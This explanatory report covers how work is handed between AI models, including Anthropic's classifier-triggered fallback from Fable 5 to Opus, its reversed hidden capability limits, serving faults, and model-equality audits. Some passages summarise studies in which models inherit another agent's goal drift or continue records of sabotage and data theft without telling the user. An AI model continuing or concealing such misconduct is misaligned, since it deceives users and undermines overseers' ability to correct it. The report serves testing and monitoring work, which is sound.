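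Ganz and colleagues call downshift a favourable compromise. That is easier to accept for Claude, where handing over the full record kept 80 per cent of the savings, than for GPT, where it kept only 14 per cent because Sol had already done most of the work before handing over. The GPT user saved 6 cents a task, but the share of tasks solved fell by 4.8 percentage points, which is one fewer solved task for every $1.25 saved.

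### When information arrives gradually

A SWE-bench task gives the full problem at the start, but people often explain what they want bit by bit. Ganz and colleagues therefore also tried 535 tasks that reveal one requirement per message, always passing on the full conversation. Here escalation worked much better, recovering 86 per cent of the quality gap for Claude and keeping 36 per cent of the savings, while downshift recovered only 31 per cent of the gap. Only the second model receives the complete task, so it helps if that model is the strong one. On the programming tasks in this set, Haiku alone solved 65 per cent and Opus alone 92 per cent. Switching from Haiku to Opus for the last message solved 80 per cent, at 40 per cent of the cost of using Opus throughout.

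In a third setting, GPT agents searched the web for the answers to 200 difficult questions. After taking over, the strong model recovered 96 per cent of the gap between the two models, so the cheap model's search had not misled it much. But inheriting about 23 steps saved the strong model only three of the 33 it usually takes, and restarting would again have been cheaper.

### Inherited habits

A model can also pick up ways of working from the record it inherits. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model carry out the first sessions of a shopping, travel-planning or web-search project and another finish it. The small model Qwen3.5-4B searched for products with short queries when it had its own history, but wrote more detailed ones after inheriting the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The large model, when given the small model's history, mentioned the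 budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the small one did.

The researchers measured each habit as

(value after the handoff − second model's usual value) ÷ (first model's usual value − second model's usual value).

The result is 0 if the second model behaves as it normally does and 1 if it fully matches the first model. Suppose the small model normally uses three words per query and the large one uses nine. If the small model uses seven after taking over from the large one, the transfer is (7 − 3) ÷ (9 − 3), or about 0.67.

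These results support the pattern that Ganz and colleagues found in coding. When the small Qwen model took over from the large one, it succeeded in 28.6 per cent of the remaining tasks with the full record and 14.7 per cent with a summary. When the large model took over from the small one, using a summary instead of the full record raised its success rate from 23.7 to 29.9 per cent, although it would have done better still without the small model's sessions. The advantage of taking over from a stronger model remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures, so mistakes in the earlier sessions do not fully explain it.

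For systems that switch back and forth between a strong and a weak model, Choi and colleagues propose keeping the strong model's record word for word and summarising the weak model's part whenever the work passes to the strong one. In all 16 combinations they tested, this scored higher than passing on everything, by 0.6 to almost 19 points.

### Rediscovering what the last agent did

One experiment seems to contradict the advice to drop the record. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a Qwen agent at 181 points in 75 SWE-bench tasks, then had Qwen itself, Gemma or Devstral take over. Giving the successor the full record, rather than only the edited files, cut the median number of actions and tool results by 57 to 59 per cent and raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 15 percentage points.

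The models probably explain the difference. KC and Budathoki used models of similar size, so the record seldom came from a much weaker model. Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks when given only the files, gained the most from the record. Also, 61 of the 181 interrupted tasks were already solved, and a record of passing tests gives the next agent a reason to leave the code alone.

The opening prompt was about 87,000 characters long with the full record, compared with 10,000 with notes. The full record still at least halved the total text the next agent had to process, because the agent explored less. Written notes reduced the number of actions and tool results by 20 to 46 per cent, but only Devstral solved clearly more tasks with them. KC and Budathoki suggest that such notes follow a fixed form, listing which files changed, which tests the agent ran and their results, what remains uncertain,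 what might need undoing and what to verify. They also told the next agent to check the notes before relying on them.

### Choosing the moment

A live system also has to decide when to hand over. Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-Switch*, trained a rule for this on full runs by a cheap and a strong model. A teacher marked a range of plausible handoff steps in each run, since trying every step would have been too expensive. The trained rule uses features of the task and warning signs in the cheap model's record, without another model call. With this rule, the system solved 159 of 274 simulated household tasks, compared with 137 when it switched at a fixed step, at a similar cost. Switching a little earlier or later could work just as well.

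A handoff can also happen after the user has already seen the first model's output. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiny model that runs on a device such as a smartwatch and immediately writes the first four to eight words of an answer. A large model in the cloud then finishes the sentence. The cloud model tends to reply to the fragment instead of continuing it, so the prompt specifies that the model's output will directly follow the fragment.

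The opening needed correcting in 3.7 to 8.4 per cent of cases. The 15 participants in a study preferred a smooth change of direction or a joke to an explicit "Correction:". That preference is a poor guide for medical or financial answers, because a smooth recovery can leave the user unaware that the opening was false.

### Continuing another model's misconduct

A second model may inherit the first model's drift away from its assigned goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from outsiders urged them to protect the environment. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much money the agent held in stocks that served the wrong goal. GPT-4o mini drifted under this pressure, while newer models working alone barely drifted in 30 steps.

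When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini, several inherited its drift from the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved even further from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned on, usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the fund experiments.

Some of this came from confusion about the inherited portfolio. In a related test, models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks. Stating that the budget included existing holdings was enough to bring GPT-5 mini back to the goal. The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the instructions told models to put insured patients first and "drift" meant treating the sickest first. The experiments therefore measure whether models follow instructions, which is not always the same as behaving well.

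In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took 500 artificial records in which an agent does something plainly harmful, such as sabotaging research or copying secret data. They cut each record off partway and asked a model to continue as if the record were its own. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92 per cent. The much older Claude 3 Haiku did so in only 58 per cent, which suggests that a system that falls back to an old model may be more likely to continue misconduct.

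Models were more likely to stop the earlier wrongdoing than to acknowledge it. Most acknowledged it in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in about 48 per cent. After a real handoff, the user might therefore never learn that the first model had copied the data.

The good results may be partly due to models detecting that the record was not their own. When asked, Opus 4.5 identified the earlier turns as not its own in 88 per cent of cases. In a separate test, models told only to continue almost never mentioned replaced turns. Developers therefore cannot rely on the second model to report them, and should have a monitor check the record before passing it on.

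### What to pass on

What is handed over should depend on the relative strength of the two models. When work moves to a weaker model, it is usually worth passing on the full record, or a summary written by the stronger model if the record is too long. Anthropic's fallback from Fable to Opus is an example, although in that case a safety classifier may have flagged part of the conversation. The full record also helps when the models are of similar strength, but a note in a fixed format is a cheaper alternative.

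When a user switches to a stronger model midway through a coding task, restarting is the best default if the user can undo the first model's changes and values a correct result more than a small saving. Passing on a summary written by the first model suits a tighter budget. Keeping the edited files but not the record of the first model's work makes sense when the edits would take a lot of work to redo. Ganz and colleagues also mention SWE-Router, which uses the cheap model's partial record to determine whether that model should continue or a strong one should restart.

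Some tasks cannot safely start over. An agent that has paid an invoice might pay it again after a restart, so the new model needs at least a list of completed actions. In a conversation, the user should not have to repeat every requirement. The system can keep the user's messages and summarise or remove the weaker model's replies, though none of these experiments tested this.

### Testing a pair of models

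Khraishi and colleagues recommend a "handoff regression" test before an upgrade or fallback. The developer has the candidate model continue past conversations from their opening turns, then compares the results with those from conversations in which the candidate writes every reply. For agents, the developer should cut real records at the points where the switching policy would act, then try handing over the full record, a summary, or the files alone, and also try restarting the task. The test should cover both directions if switches can occur in both. The score should count only what the second model does, because otherwise the first model's early mistakes will look like effects of the handoff, as they did on Multi-IF.

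The number of tasks depends on how often two arrangements give different outcomes. If they disagree on a share s of tasks and the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d in the success rate, the test needs about

n ≈ 8s / d²

tasks. With disagreement on 15 per cent of tasks, detecting a difference of five points takes about 480. A test with 200 tasks would reliably detect only differences of about eight points, and one with 24 only differences of about 22.

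A developer with many models can use prefix influence and suffix susceptibility to decide which pairs to test first, if the estimates come from similar tasks. Some of the test records should contain errors, abandoned goals and misconduct, with separate scores for whether the second model continues them, stops or tells the user. Good behaviour on ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model will behave well after a handoff. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following its developer's instructions over a user's, yet it was one of the most likely to inherit another model's drift.

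Once handoffs are live, the system should log which model wrote each turn. Engineers can then compare the first reply after each switch with replies at the same stage of conversations that stayed on one model.

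## Claude Fable 5 and the fallback to a less capable model

Companies usually switch models to get better or cheaper answers, but on June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched a system that deliberately switched some requests to a less capable model. When a safety classifier flagged a request to Claude Fable 5 on certain subjects, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Fable 5 answered most requests itself.

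### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic offers the same weights under two names. Claude Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted, and at launch only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, or collecting a model's answers to train a competing one.

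At the launch, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to make attacks much easier and cheaper. Its skill at predicting how changes to a harmless virus would affect its shell could help with gene therapy, but also with designing dangerous viruses. A researcher and a criminal may send the same request. Refusing it would leave the researcher with nothing, while a fallback at least provides an answer from a model already on public sale.

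The fallback also let Anthropic release Fable 5 before its classifiers were precise. At first, almost all biology questions triggered them. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

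The fallback is safe only if the second model is too weak to give dangerous help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the classifiers caught cybersecurity tasks so reliably that Fable 5 performed about as well on them as Opus 4.8 did.

### What "less than 5 per cent of sessions" means

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average is a poor guide to any one user's experience. Suppose that biologists account for 4 per cent of sessions and are switched to the fallback model in 90 per cent of them, while everyone else is switched in 1 per cent. The average is then 4.6 per cent, even though biologists keep the model they selected for the full session only 10 per cent of the time.

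Long tasks are also more likely to trigger a switch than short chats. If a typical session has 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, then a 5 per cent chance of a flag per session means about 0.26 per cent per request. An agent that makes 200 requests would then have a 40 per cent chance of at least one switch. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so an agent can trigger them with material its user never typed. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the system card as reporting that 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through, which fits this pattern.

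### From a flag to a second model

In Anthropic's apps, automatic switching is on by default. When a request is flagged, the app re-runs it on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the reply with that model's name. Users can turn switching off, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to another model.

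Developers who use the models through the programming interface (API) receive a refusal when a request is flagged, unless they have requested the fallback. This default protects them from answers by a model they have never tested, but a developer can overlook the setting. The refusal arrives as a normal, successful response, so software that checks only for errors will not detect it.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that only a decision by a safety classifier triggers a switch from Fable to another model. The policy therefore limits what Fable will do. If Fable is overloaded or has a server fault, or if the customer has reached their rate limit, the API returns that error without trying another model, so the policy does not keep a service running during an outage.

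The developer can let Anthropic choose the next model or name up to three models for the API to try in order. Anthropic recommends a model for each category of flagged request. Any model the developer names must be a permitted target, and Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. If every model refuses the request, the developer receives the last refusal.

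The API inserts a *boundary marker* wherever the output switches from one model to another. The marker is a small block of data that names both models and the category of the flag. A separate record lists every attempt and the tokens it used. The developer's software has to send the marker back in the same place on the next turn, because the API uses its position to check the blocks of reasoning around it.

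The next model's input depends on when the classifier acts. If Fable has produced no output, the next model receives the original request. If the user is watching Fable's reply appear, the next model continues from the unfinished text, without the reasoning or tool calls behind it. If the software is waiting for a complete reply, the API discards the unfinished text and the next model answers from the beginning. Among Anthropic's models, only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can read Fable 5.1's reasoning from earlier turns, so the next model loses that too. Weaker models solved fewer coding tasks when they lost a stronger model's record, so a switch late in a long task may reduce quality more than one at the start.

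If the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the API skips it and returns the refusal, with the name of a model the developer can try directly. A busy service that has not reserved enough capacity on Opus will get refusals instead of fallback responses when demand is highest. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and successful fallbacks separately and to raise an alarm if the gap grows. An agent's helpers need their own fallback setting, because the main agent's setting does not carry over to model calls made inside a tool.

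### Staying on the second model

After a fallback, the API uses *sticky routing*, which keeps a conversation on the model it was last sent to. The API stores a fingerprint of the conversation so far and the name of the model that answered. For about an hour, later requests in that conversation go straight to the same model if they have fallback turned on. Anthropic does not guarantee this, so developers have to be ready for Fable to get another request at any time.

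Sticky routing keeps the conversation on the second model because the flagged message remains in the transcript. Fable's classifiers would probably flag it again on every turn, and the user would wait, and sometimes pay, for each failed attempt. Sticky routing also prevents rapid switching between the two models, as hysteresis does in control systems, and avoids the extra prompt-cache costs. After most refusals, Anthropic credits the cost of building the second model's cache, so the customer does not pay twice for a single switch.

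Because the fallback persists, one false alarm can affect many replies. If a classifier wrongly flags the fifth message of a 40-message conversation that lasts less than an hour, Opus may write 36 replies instead of one. The fallback has no time limit in the apps. Even if the user selects Fable again, the old message may trigger another fallback unless the user edits it. OpenAI routes messages from people in distress one at a time, which limits the effect of a false alarm but changes the tone of a conversation twice.

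Sticky turns have no boundary marker because no model declined anything on those turns. Developers who count only markers will underestimate how much of the work Opus is doing, so they should check the model name attached to each reply.

### The hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 launched with one more restriction, which Anthropic left out of its launch post and described only in the system card. It applied to requests about building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. According to the original passage, reproduced in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), Anthropic would make Fable's answers to these requests less effective without telling the user or falling back to another model. It would do this by changing the prompt, by adding *steering vectors* (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction) or by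 training a small set of extra weights, which would amount to switching models without changing the name.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. It said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also restrain people who ignore the terms.

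Researchers and developers objected within hours. Ready (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that ordinary companies now train models too, including Ready's own small travel business. A developer who got a bad answer about such a model could not tell whether Fable had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden limit had taken effect.

The low average rate does little to weaken this objection. Suppose 5 per cent of Fable's answers are bad for ordinary reasons and every hidden limit also produces a bad answer. The limits would then account for fewer than 1 in 100 bad answers across all traffic, but about 90 in 100 for a developer with 30 per cent of requests affected. Without a notice, developers cannot know whether the limits cause few or most of their bad answers.

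Hidden limits also remove feedback that helps a company correct its classifiers, because users cannot report false alarms they do not see. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that the limits could expand without outsiders noticing, and that AI safety researchers, whose work often resembles frontier development, were already hesitant to use Fable. One reader of the article later saw a fallback notice while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. They wrote that the answer was good and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

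The best argument for secrecy is that people testing a safeguard can learn from a visible notice exactly what the safeguard catches. The article gives this argument but asks why Anthropic then chose visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous.

About a day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, as reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Users would now know when a safeguard had acted, but the spokesperson warned that they might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. By June 11, Anthropic had revised the system card, and flagged requests about frontier development fell back to an Opus model, as other flagged requests already did.

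Commentators disagreed on whether this settled the matter. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted the visible cybersecurity and biology filters as consistent with Anthropic's views but called the hidden limit the damaging part. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the secrecy a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help rivals build frontier models.

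In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, also objected to limiting competitors, even with a notice, and compared it to Microsoft forbidding developers to write rival applications on Windows. Goldman reports that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI told readers that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. A notice addresses the complaint about deception but not these complaints about competition.

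### Measuring a system made of several models

A benchmark score for Fable 5 depends on how the tester treats flagged tasks. Let f be the share of tasks that the second model answers, a the success rate of Fable on the rest, and b the success rate of the second model on the flagged tasks. The score of the whole system is

(1 − f) · a + f · b.

A tester who counts every refusal as a failure sets b to zero. One who leaves out the flagged tasks reports a alone.

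The fallback can make a large difference to a benchmark score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another article in The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18 per cent with the fallback, ranking second, and 55.56 per cent with refusals counted as failures, ranking 94th. The gap is f · b, the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a refusal, so the classifiers must have stopped at least 37.6 per cent of the questions. The lower score is what a developer with no fallback would get, and is not evidence that Fable is bad at science. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers economically useful tasks, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent.

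In Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable outcomes, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed alone. When its safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6 per cent. The combined rate was 22.0 per cent, behind 24.0 for GPT-5.5. These figures are not fully consistent. Agents' Last Exam reports refusals on about 35 per cent of tasks, which would give a combined rate of 21.0 per cent, but a rate of 22.0 implies that only about 15 per cent were diverted. Partly diverted tasks may have been counted in different ways.

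The gap between 22.8 and 17.6 per cent does not measure the harm done by the switch, because the classifiers select tasks by subject and the flagged tasks may be harder. A fair comparison needs the same weights on the same tasks, with and without the safeguards. Outsiders could not run one because Mythos 5 was not public.

Anthropic published such a comparison on September 1, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share their weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards had intervened. The 66 tasks covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, so most of these interventions were probably false alarms.

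The size of the loss is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors were independent, the 5.1-point difference would have a standard error of 2.8 points and would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But both versions attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise.

Testers also need to know which model produced each answer. Claude Code recorded Fable 5's fallbacks in a log, not in the reply, so testers had to search the logs to separate the two models' answers. *Fallbacks*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how its testing software, Inspect, records the model behind every answer and counts the fallbacks in each task. Inspect can also stop a task with an error after a refusal, so that the refusal isn't scored as zero and mistaken for a real failure.

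The most useful report for a customer would give the whole system's score, the share of tasks diverted in each subject and the names of the models involved. It would also need a date, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

A system that switches between models can also differ in safety from each model on its own. According to a passage of the system card quoted by paddo, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured "slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1 alone. The fallback model answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. When a classifier diverts a request, the stronger model never receives it and so can't refuse it. Opus has less knowledge that could be dangerous, which limits the harm, but a developer who tested each model separately would miss the effect.

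### Stricter in July, narrower by September

Fable 5 was available for three days before Anthropic suspended it. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a second model after learning of a report about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the weakness exposed only routine defensive work that less capable models could also do. Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

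Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Under this *safety margin*, as Anthropic calls it, a request passes only if it looks clearly safe. The margin for Fable 5 was already larger than in any earlier launch. The July classifier flagged still more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

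Some users concluded that Anthropic had weakened the model itself, but according to paddo, a rerun of the BridgeBench benchmark traced the decline to the classifier, which was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the score on the Apex Sway benchmark fell by about 10 points from June, with the largest losses in tasks about monitoring running software. Small benchmarks can shift by several points by chance, so these results are better evidence that coding work suffered than of how much it suffered.

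In August Anthropic revised the biology classifier by rewriting its rules for what to flag, asking experts to comment on them and retraining it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Fable should now answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

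The 85 per cent reduction covers all biology fallbacks. It does not measure what share of the remaining flags are mistaken or what share of dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Anthropic announced 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions with Fable 5.1 and, for some users, roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The biology figure is probably the August improvement reported again, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the same biological safeguards as for Fable 5. The cybersecurity classifier now lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still triggers more readily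 than Opus 5's, because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks and Anthropic wanted a wider margin.

The destination of a flagged request now depends on its subject. The table gives the arrangement for Fable 5 and 5.1.

| Flagged subject | Model that answers by default | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology, chemistry and life sciences | Opus 5 | Yes |
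| Building frontier language models | An Opus model | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | None recommended in the API | Yes |

Anthropic matches each model's safeguards to its abilities in each subject. Opus 5 is the newer and stronger of the two fallback models, but it has its own cybersecurity classifiers. Cybersecurity requests fall back directly to Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 might decline them and cause a second switch.

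Anthropic charges for early refusals in subjects where it measures few false positives, to disrupt large-scale attempts to defeat the safeguards. But it counts a flag as a false positive only when the request is outside the classifier's intended scope, and legitimate dual-use research is within that scope. A toxicologist with a legitimate question may therefore pay for Fable's refusal as well as Opus's answer. Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology or drug development, and offers vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions.

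## Anthropic's misrouted requests of 2025 and the detection of unannounced changes

Anthropic's app showed a notice when a safety classifier moved a Fable 5 conversation to another model. In the summer of 2025, some users of older Claude models had received worse answers without any notice, because Anthropic did not know that anything had changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models. Nobody had decided to switch anything, and the model names stayed the same.

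### Requests sent to the wrong servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. From August 5, its routing software sent about 0.8 per cent of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to these servers by mistake, and the answers were worse. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more there, and the share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on August 31.

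Anthropic did not say whether the misconfigured route led to different weights, so this may not strictly have been a model switch. The effect on users was much the same, because the next reply came from a different version under the same name.

Because the routing was sticky, follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, and some users were affected far more than others. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 requests in one conversation, and 0.8 per cent of all requests, or 400, go to the wrong server. If each request were routed independently, about 330 people would have at least one misrouted, usually only one. If the server never changed within a conversation, eight people would have all 50 misrouted and the other 992 would have none. The real case lay between these two. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

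The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted also depended on where people bought access. It peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Two developers using the same model that month could therefore disagree in good faith about whether it had become worse.

### Two faults in how the models chose words

On August 25, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might contain a Thai word. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

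The third fault began on August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates) and was caused by an attempted repair. Before drawing the next token at random, the software finds the most probable candidates. Some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes left off the list. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August it rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which had also been hiding a second problem. A fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

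Anthropic confirmed this fault in Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there as well. They later replaced the approximate method with an exact one that runs slightly less efficiently.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic already checked releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary deployments. The benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. User complaints began in early August but looked like normal variation. When they jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with a routine load-balancing change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if the user had not reported them.

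A small share of misrouted requests is hard to detect from the overall success rate. If misrouted requests succeed 60 per cent of the time and the rest succeed 80 per cent of the time, misrouting 0.8 per cent of traffic lowers the overall rate by 0.16 percentage points. By the formula for A/B tests given earlier, detecting that drop requires about a million requests in each group. Misrouting 16 per cent of traffic lowers the rate by 3.2 points, which requires about 2,600 requests in each group. Comparing the two types of server directly would require about 84 requests for each, but only the provider knows which server answered each request.

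According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, the company had acted against every cause by September 12, 38 days after the first fault began. It then promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. The second change matters most for misrouting, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server cannot reveal that customers' requests go elsewhere. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters and began work on tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy.

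### A second post-mortem in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 led to a similar investigation. This time Anthropic had made all three changes deliberately but misjudged their effects. The shorter default reasoning lasted from March 4 to April 7, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning from March 26 to April 10, and the instruction to write shorter replies from April 16 to 20. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

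The continuous tests of the model servers that Anthropic promised in 2025 would not have caught these problems, because the faults were in the products built on top of those servers. Programmers who called the models directly were unaffected. Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately, and gradually releases changes that might reduce quality. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers get. The problems damaged trust considerably. Fortune (2026) describes cancelled subscriptions and users who felt that the company had denied a real problem for weeks.

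### The ChatGPT drift study

Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day. Customers who doubt this need a way to check it from outside. A well-known early attempt at such a check was *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper's first edition reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and that the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

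The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that both results depended on how the study measured ability. Every number in the prime test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither could do the task. A test made up of composite numbers would have shown a huge improvement. The June version also wrapped its programs in formatting marks that display code neatly in a chat window. The study ran the replies unedited, so the marks made working code fail.

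The behaviour had still changed, and a developer whose software ran the replies directly would have had a fault to repair. The study also compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. An unannounced change is harder to detect, because the tester does not know when to look or which ability to test.

### A test for whether two models are the same

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text of replies directly, so the tester doesn't have to choose an ability to measure. The method tests whether two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. One set comes from the service under test, Q, and the other from a reference, P, which may be open weights run on the tester's own computer or the same service at an earlier date.

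The tester begins with 25 prompts, each a snippet of Wikipedia that the model has to continue for up to 50 tokens. Both sides use the same settings and produce about ten continuations per prompt, or 250 each. The tester then takes pairs of continuations of the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. Let A(P, P) be the average count for two continuations from the reference, A(Q, Q) for two from the service, and A(P, Q) for one of each. The distance is

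D = A(P, P) + A(Q, Q) − 2 · A(P, Q).

If two reference continuations match at 12 positions on average, two continuations from the service match at 14, and one of each match at 10, then D is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sides run the same model, all three averages should be nearly equal and D should be close to zero. Statisticians call this kind of distance a *maximum mean discrepancy*.

Finally, the tester decides how large D must be to count as a difference, since even two samples from the same model rarely give a D of exactly zero. The tester draws two fresh samples from the reference, calculates D between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. If at most 5 per cent of these distances are as large as the one measured for the service, the tester rejects the idea that the models are the same. A tester who can't draw that many samples can repeatedly shuffle the existing replies between the two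 groups and recalculate D each time, but this test is somewhat less likely to detect a real difference.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered. They *quantized* some, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing power. They added a *watermark* to others, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test's median power was 77.4 per cent, but it varied widely between models.

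| Model | 4-bit weights detected | 8-bit weights detected | Watermark detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

The test flagged Gemma-2 with 8-bit weights no more often than an unchanged model. It detected swaps to a completely different model much more easily, catching all of them except some between members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75 per cent.

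The test can miss a difference between two models because it compares each position separately. Suppose one model outputs either "yes yes" or "no no", with equal probability, and another outputs "yes" or "no" at random for each word. Both output "yes" half the time at each position, so D is zero although the models behave differently. Such a coincidence is unlikely in longer and more varied text.

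In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 *endpoints*, the addresses at which companies offer a particular model, for four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven failed, differing from Meta's weights at both of the usual levels of numerical precision. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and one was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failure does not show why an endpoint differs. It also does not show that the endpoint is worse, since distance predicted differences in coding accuracy only moderately well. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded the company, but the team did not share the work with it before publication.

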